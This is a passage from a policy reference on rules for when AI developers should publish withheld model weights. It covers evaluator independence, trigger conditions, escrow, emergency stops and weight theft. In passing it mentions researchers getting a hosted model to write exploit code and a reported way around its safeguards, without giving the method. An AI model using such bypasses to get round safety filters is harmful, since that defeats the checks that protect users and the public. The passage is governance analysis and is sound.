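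A special committee of independent directors with no stake in the outcome first reviewed the share plan and unanimously recommended it. Meta could send model releases to a similar committee. That would keep executives out of the decision, but it wouldn't protect the committee's members from losing their seats later.

The board's new role would be a real change on paper. Under the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves each deployment, and the board only oversees product and regulatory compliance. The Chief AI Officer also runs the evaluation process, and the two officials together assign each model's risk level before safeguards. They and the company's internal governance team also receive employees' complaints that Meta has broken the framework. A board with its own authority could correct this concentration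 of roles.

But Zuckerberg doesn't say what happens if the directors find that a model fails the criteria. He lets them review it but gives them no express veto and no duty to publish the result. He also doesn't mention a budget for their own testers. Without one, the directors would depend on evidence from the people whose work they are reviewing. For example, Meta's safety and security teams wrote the evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1.

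Patience wrote in August that the real test of the plan would come when a frontier-class model was up for release. Muse Spark Open was arguably that test. Meta announced on 15 October that the model had met the thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from the one it used in April. The announcement didn't mention the board. The directors may have approved the criteria and reviewed the release in private, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether they made a ruling or what their reasons were.

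The plan also depends on Zuckerberg continuing to want it. Austin (2026), a former Meta vice president of civil rights, wondered in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* "which Mark Zuckerberg wrote it". In the August essay, Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide version of the process would be helpful. By mid-September he was saying that each company must make sure its own technology is safe, though he was responding to calls for a joint slowdown (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

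Zuckerberg's second argument is that companies face major liability if their AI causes harm. In *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Kanchwala reports that Zuckerberg also pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse's rollout for additional checks. Liability does give directors a reason to be careful, but probably a weaker one when the weights are open, because a victim would have to trace the harm to a copy that a stranger had altered and run in private.

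### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

Private evaluators such as METR have the technical skill that most directors lack, but they work on the developer's terms. OpenAI, for example, picked the reviewers of its gpt-oss tests and limited what METR could suggest. Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the developer's goodwill to get access again.

Ownership can create a less visible tie. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta's scientists tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a benchmark that university researchers developed with the data company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was taking a 49% stake in Scale as part of a $14.3 billion investment. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. He is now Meta's Chief AI Officer, one of the two officials who can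 approve a deployment. The university led the work on the benchmark, and none of this shows that the benchmark favours Meta, but a release rule should require developers to disclose such ties.

Letting the developer choose the evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to release, and a competent evaluator would wrongly pass it 20% of the time. If the developer privately hires three evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five it is 67%. The developer could then publish only a favourable report. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to register each evaluation before it starts and publish every result.

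There is good evidence from environmental auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

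### Accrediting auditors

Proposals for accredited AI auditors would make some of those changes permanent. A public body would set standards of competence, forbid auditors from holding shares in the developers they examine, and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. The strongest version would also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, was weaker. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits.

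A common objection to giving certified developers legal protection is that it would reward them for getting a certificate, even one that meant little. If developers could choose their certifier, the lenient ones would also win the most business. Removing the legal protection would solve the first problem, and assigning certifiers at random would solve the second.

Two other objections are harder to answer. One is that auditors need something definite to audit. Accountants can compare a company's books with long-established rules, but AI developers have no standard way of stating risk, as Cotra complains. Accreditation now could give weak tests official approval. This objection is much stronger against a general certificate of safety than against checks of file hashes, dates or the number of tasks a model solved, so an accreditation scheme could start with those checks.

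The other problem is a shortage of qualified people. Anyone who can elicit a leading model's full ability in biology or hacking is also valuable to developers, so auditors may have worked for the companies they examine or hope to do so. A permanent ban on moving between auditing and working for developers would leave too few auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to make auditors wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined.

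### What governments can examine

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain have done much of the best public testing of open-weight models, including the comparisons with closed models described earlier. At least three AISI staff helped write Casper and colleagues' paper on managing the risks of open weights.

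The institutes did most of this testing after publication, when they needed nobody's permission. Kimi K3 was a partial exception, because the two institutes reported on its cyber abilities a week after the hosted launch and a few days before Moonshot published the weights. A short government test can therefore fit into even an eleven-day lag, though neither institute could have made Moonshot wait.

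In the summer of 2026, following an executive order of 2 June, the White House worked on a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework, then unpublished, concentrated on cybersecurity risks from the leading American developers and would not apply to open-weight models. Reports soon afterwards suggested that it might include open models, and it remains unclear whether it did.

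Under the exemption, the government could vet a withheld model as a closed product at its hosted launch, when the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. The developer could then publish the weights a year later without another review. Publication is irreversible and removes the safeguards that the first review took into account. Because the vetting is voluntary, including open models would close this gap only for developers who chose to take part.

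In the August essay, Zuckerberg opposes a fixed review timeline and warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign models take the lead. He proposes instead that developers give the government intermediate versions during training and provide engineers to help secure critical systems. This could give some defenders an early start, but it couldn't replace a test of the final weights, which may have abilities the intermediate versions lacked.

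The European Commission has stronger legal powers than any other candidate. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (broadly, large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model through an API or with deeper access, including to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers that don't comply, and to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

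Publishing the weights affects which of the Act's duties apply. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's decision on the weights would determine how it files in Europe. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation, but not if the model poses a systemic risk, as a model dangerous enough to withhold usually would. Muse Spark Open's licence might not count as free and open-source anyway, because it limits commercial use.

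However, the Act doesn't make a developer wait for the Commission's approval, and a recall can't remove copies people have already downloaded. To stop a release, the Commission would have to know about it beforehand and act quickly. The Commission also enforces the Act, not a developer's own release rule, so it has no obvious basis for certifying that an open model has caught up with a withheld one unless the developer relies on that comparison to meet a legal duty.

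### Governments and rivals as interested parties

A government may want its own country's open models to succeed. Zuckerberg argues that American open models should be the best in the world and asks Washington to remove obstacles to them. A government that agrees has a reason to judge Meta's models leniently and to publicise the faults of Chinese models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls meant to slow China's AI industry.

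CAISI's results may still be right. It described its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, and AISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro months behind the leading closed models. But the US and UK governments are close allies. A release rule could require agreement between institutes from countries with different commercial interests, though this would slow the decision and give more people access to the weights.

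Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults that a friendly evaluator would miss. They also gain if a rival's weights stay private, since a free model takes customers from paid ones. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits, for instance, concerned a competitor's product. Anyone with enough hardware can check such a warning once the weights are public, but not before. A competitor should therefore be able to submit evidence and propose tests, but have no vote on the result.

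### Certifying a condition and judging a release

A verifier can check whether the developer met its stated condition, which is a matter of fact. It can also judge whether releasing the weights is wise, but that means weighing benefits to some people against harm to others, and technical skill gives an evaluator no special right to decide that.

| Rule | What a verifier can certify | What someone else has to judge |
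|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | The period has ended | Whether it was long enough |
| Successor trigger | The new model is on general sale and beats the old one by the stated margin | Whether defenders gain enough to offset the danger |
| Catch-up trigger | An open model matches the withheld one on the named dangers | Whether a second dangerous model is acceptable |
| Clean-record trigger | The monitoring found no listed incident, and it catches a known share of misuse | Whether the possible number of missed incidents is tolerable |
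| Evidence-based trigger | The altered weights scored below the threshold | Whether the threshold is in the right place |

METR kept to the first question when it reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss without assessing whether OpenAI should publish. It is also easier to find a verifier for a narrow task like this. The commenter on the forum proposal described earlier objected that nobody has a reason to certify that society is ready for a model. People would blame the certifier if the model did harm, but would rarely notice the benefits lost through a refusal. An evaluator who certifies only a test result risks much less blame.

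A developer can, however, present a narrow certificate as an endorsement. The verifier should therefore list the condition, the exact files and the date on the certificate, and state that it has not judged the release itself.

A verifier may also learn something that the condition doesn't cover. Suppose an altered model scores 45 against a limit of 50, but during the tests a new tool comes out that would probably raise the score to 55. The verifier has to certify the result of 45, because changing the condition afterwards would let it block any release it disliked. It should also report the tool immediately to whoever can stop the release, who should have to respond publicly before the weights come out.

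## Combining the rules and making them binding

Claude Fable 5 is useful for comparing the rules because its launch, its successor and its first open equivalent all have known dates, although Anthropic has never proposed to publish its weights. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, the same day, gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

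### One model under five rules

The table shows the earliest date each rule would have opened the weights. The release dates of the other models come from Raschka.

| Rule | Event | Earliest date | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor trigger | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Catch-up trigger, overall score | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 148 |
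| Successor trigger with a 90-day wait | Fable 5.1 has been on sale for 90 days | 30 November | 174 |
| Fixed period | Six months pass | 9 December | 183 |
| Clean-record trigger | Fable 5 completes 180 unbroken days of hosted use | 28 December | 202 |
| Evidence-based trigger | The altered weights pass a test | None so far | – |

The successor date might be earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In early September, Opus 5 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 50 for Fable 5 and 53 for Fable 5.1, according to figures reposted by the newsletter The Code. Its one-point lead over Fable 5 would not satisfy a rule with a sensible margin. Fable 5.1 is a stronger candidate for the successor, since Anthropic reports that it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests.

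No open model appears to have matched Fable 5's overall score before 4 November. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's level 95 days before Moonshot published it in July, and well before Fable 5 came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) also placed K3 behind Fable 5. In early September, the two best open models, K3 and GLM-5.3, both scored 44. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives K3.1 Pro's score as 55 and calls the model the first open or soon-to-be-open one to do so well against the frontier.

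A catch-up rule about hacking might still not have opened the weights in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, but Barry estimated it was six to seven months behind on cyber tests overall, and Fable 5 was less than three months old when its weights came out.

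The clean-record date is late because hosted access stopped three days after launch. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

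The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. This episode would probably not count as an incident under a rule limited to serious help to attackers, but it would under a rule that counts government intervention.

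In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5, which has the same weights, affected real people and organisations. A clean-record rule that covered testers as well as customers would also have had to count that test.

Even a perfect record with customers would provide little evidence about Fable 5's risks in hacking or biology, because Anthropic's filters pass flagged requests in these fields to a weaker model. In the company's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic also loosened the biology filter during the period. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update on 7 August that cut diversions of biology requests by about 85%, so a 180-day record under the looser filter could not be complete before 3 February 2027.

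A test of the weights would almost certainly have kept them closed in June. At launch, Anthropic warned that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's cyber abilities to cause serious damage. Its Mythos-class models also beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, although they weren't trained for it. Anthropic benefits when its models look powerful, but these results came without the retraining that a determined attacker would add.

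### Any condition or every condition

A developer can require one, some or all of several conditions to be met before it opens the weights. For Fable 5, the basic successor rule gives 1 September, the catch-up rule 4 November and the six-month rule 9 December. The developer would open the weights in September if any one condition is enough, in November if it requires any two, and in December if it requires all three. If it adds a test of the weights as a fourth condition, the September date stays the same, but the December release happens only if the model passes.

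Suppose each of three conditions has a 10% chance of passing a model that should stay closed, and a 10% chance of blocking one that should be opened. If the errors are independent, the combined rules go wrong this often:

| Conditions required | Opens a model that should stay closed | Blocks a model that should be opened |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
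| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

The rules' errors often aren't independent. A catch-up test and a test of the weights both depend on how well testers draw out the withheld model's abilities. A developer can pass both by giving the model poor tools, so requiring both protects much less than the table suggests. Combining a catch-up test with a minimum period avoids this problem, because weak testing doesn't shorten the period.

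The way the conditions are combined also affects which ones are worth gaming. Under "whichever comes first", a developer eager to publish needs only one weak condition, which it might meet by calling a minor update a successor. A reluctant developer has to block every condition, and it can't block a calendar date. Under "only when all are met", the eager developer has to satisfy every condition, while the reluctant one can keep the weights closed by never naming a successor or by replacing the catch-up test whenever an open model does well on it.

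### Permission first, duty later

A rule can guard against both kinds of developer by changing from a permission to a duty over time. It could work in three stages:

1. For the first 90 days of general hosted access, the developer may not publish the weights.
2. After that, it may publish them once the altered weights pass a test whose threshold it fixed before launch.
3. After 18 months, an outside verifier runs the test. If the model passes, the developer must publish. If it fails or the result is unclear, the verifier tests it again every six months.

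The minimum period stops a developer from rushing out the weights to undercut a competitor, and gives outsiders time to examine the developer's test results. The final date stops a reluctant developer from avoiding the test or running one too weak to be conclusive, because the developer loses control of the test on that date. No one has to publish a model that fails.

For Fable 5, the minimum period would have ended on 7 September 2026, and the verifier would take over on 9 December 2027. A successor or an equally capable open model would be a reason to repeat the test early, because either can change how much harm a release would add, but neither would be enough on its own to open the weights.

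This rule is cautious, so some harmless models would stay closed because their test results were unclear. A developer that found this too cautious could let the verifier pass models with unclear results in less dangerous fields, but it should choose those fields before the tests.

### Whether to promise at all

The case for automatic release is that a developer can always find a reason to wait, such as another test to run or another defence to finish, and each extra month looks harmless by itself. xAI's overdue promise to open Grok 3 shows how easily a developer can miss a date when release depends on it acting and nobody can force it to.

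In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject "a precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks". They want a cost-benefit analysis for each release, with thorough testing and an independent evaluation if a model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. One of their reasons is that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than it was when its developer tested it. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

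Suppose, as in the invented example at the start of this reference, that releasing a harmless model brings 100 units of benefit, releasing a dangerous one does 300 units of harm, and the chance of danger is 20%. Automatic release is then worth 20 units (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), leaving out the loss from waiting, which is the same either way. If the developer is free to choose, suppose it recognises and withholds every dangerous model, but also finds an excuse to withhold a fraction *e* of the harmless ones. Its choice is worth 80 × (1 − *e*) units, so automatic release is better only if *e* is above 75%.

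If the chance of danger is only 5%, automatic release is worth 80 and the developer's free choice is worth 95 × (1 − *e*), so automatic release is better if the developer withholds more than about 16% of harmless models. The argument for automatic release is therefore strongest for models that are very probably safe, which would usually pass a test anyway.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues object to promises made without regard to the risks, but a developer can promise to run a particular test by a particular date and publish the weights if the model passes. Meta, where Wang is now chief AI officer, did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2, though less formally. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe keeping dangerous models from spreading as a way to give society time to prepare, not as a permanent defence, which leaves room for a later release.

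Others would hardly ever open the most capable models. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned about humans losing control of AI, told the US government that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident this won't cause significant harm. It also said that nobody has a reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities, even after training. Together, these positions would keep almost any powerful model closed. MIRI accepts that outside researchers would lose something important, and suggests that governments fund ways to study a model's internals without releasing its weights.

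*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into three tiers and says that nobody should publish the weights of any system in the top tier. Each system gets four ratings, for capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so one top-tier rating is enough to keep the weights closed.

This might not mean "never" for a particular model. The proposal describes the top tier as systems "at or near the frontier", and a model there today will fall behind as others improve. But it also says that tests of dangerous abilities should largely decide which systems belong in that tier, and a model doesn't lose those abilities as it ages. Developers can't use the proposal to decide about an ageing model until it specifies which standard takes precedence.

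One objection to a permanent ban is that someone else will publish an equivalent model. In 2024 MIRI estimated that open models were about two years behind, but K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5's overall score in less than five months. The proposal concedes that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting access concentrates power. It aims only to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

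That reply is weaker for abilities that open developers deliberately leave out. If Moonshot's cuts to its hacking data worked, Fable 5's weights would give attackers hacking abilities that K3.1 Pro doesn't. The more carefully other developers limit their open models, the more harm one unrestricted release can add.

### What holds a developer to its promise

A promise to open a model's weights should bind the developer even if it changes its mind, but someone should still be able to stop a dangerous release. The usual ways of making a promise binding differ in how well they meet each requirement.

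| Mechanism | If the developer refuses to publish | If the model proves too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | It loses only reputation | It can hold back the weights |
| Licence that converts by date | Nothing happens, unless others already have the weights | Others who have the weights may still publish them |
| Escrow with a third party | The third party publishes | The third party holds back, if its instructions allow |
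| Contract | The other party can sue | The duty lapses, if the contract allows |
| Law | A court or regulator can impose penalties | The authorities can forbid publication |

A public statement can be enough when the date is near and the developer wants to publish anyway. On 23 October Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, only twelve days later, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms their release.

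A licence that converts by date, such as the Business Source License, would have no effect on withheld weights unless the developer had already given copies to others, such as hosting companies or universities. Those holders could then publish the weights on the conversion date without asking the developer. But MIRI points out that weights are safer when they are stored in fewer places, and mentions the leaks of Meta's LLaMA-1 and a Mistral model.

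Escrow means giving a copy of the model's weights to an independent agent with instructions for when to release it. Software customers use escrow to get a supplier's code if the supplier goes bankrupt. It would also protect against a developer deleting an old model before the release date. To limit the risk of theft, the developer could encrypt the weights, have the agent store them offline, and split the key among five organisations so that any three can rebuild it. If each organisation has a 5% chance of losing its part to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance of the thief getting at least three parts is about 0.1%, and the thief would still need the encrypted files.

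Splitting the key also spreads the power to stop a release. At least three of the five organisations would have to refuse to hand over their parts to block publication. The developer should choose organisations with different interests, for the same reasons that it shouldn't choose its own verifier.

A contract needs another party that wants the weights and can afford to sue, such as a group of universities or a large customer. Courts often award money instead of ordering someone to act, so the size of the penalty matters. If exclusive access earns the developer $10 million a month, five months of delay covers a single penalty of $50 million, and any further delay is profitable. A penalty that grows each month by more than the developer earns from waiting would keep delay unprofitable.

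Law can bind an unwilling developer, and it can also override the other mechanisms. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. An order to keep a model from all foreign nationals would in practice forbid publishing its weights, because anyone in the world could then download them. Any contract or escrow agreement should therefore specify what happens to the release date while such an order is in force.

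### Emergency stops

A hosted model can be shut off within hours of an order. The June order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic shut off both models the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not have recalled published weights, so anyone with the power to stop a release needs to know the release date in advance.

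The order also shows what can go wrong. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but says they should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

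A way around a hosted model's safeguards would be a poor reason to stop the release of its weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. After the dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale for such bypasses. It scores how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find it and turn it into an attack. Only the first two scores would matter much for open weights. A stop should depend on new evidence about what the model can do, or about what attackers can already do without it.

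A stop should be easy to start, because a short delay does little harm compared with a dangerous release. In the earlier example, a six-month delay lost 10 units, so an 18-day stop would lose about 1. Releasing a dangerous model did 300 units of harm, so the stop is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of preventing such a release. But ten of these stops in a row would add up to six months, so extending a stop should be harder than starting one.

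The developer, the verifier and a government authority could each have the right to call a stop. Whoever calls one should name the danger in writing and show the evidence to the verifier. The stop should end after 30 days unless the verifier agrees that the evidence justifies more time, and the same party shouldn't be able to use the same evidence for a second stop. If a government's evidence is secret, a reviewer with the necessary clearance could examine it. These rules can't override a legal order, but they would prevent a developer from using an informal request as an excuse to wait indefinitely.

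A stop, like any other delay, also gives thieves more time to steal the weights. If the chance of theft is 5% a year, it is about 2.5% over six months and 7.4% over 18 months. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting weights well enough to resist well-funded terrorist groups and insiders, including employees who want to publish the weights on principle. They think it implausible that companies could protect weights from the most capable states without driving away much of the industry's talent.

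A rule that ends the wait after a theft should depend on who has the weights. If they are on a public download site, attackers already have them, and official publication mainly helps everyone else. If only a foreign intelligence service has them, publication would also give them to criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a release could be far worse than the theft, so theft by a state shouldn't automatically trigger their release.
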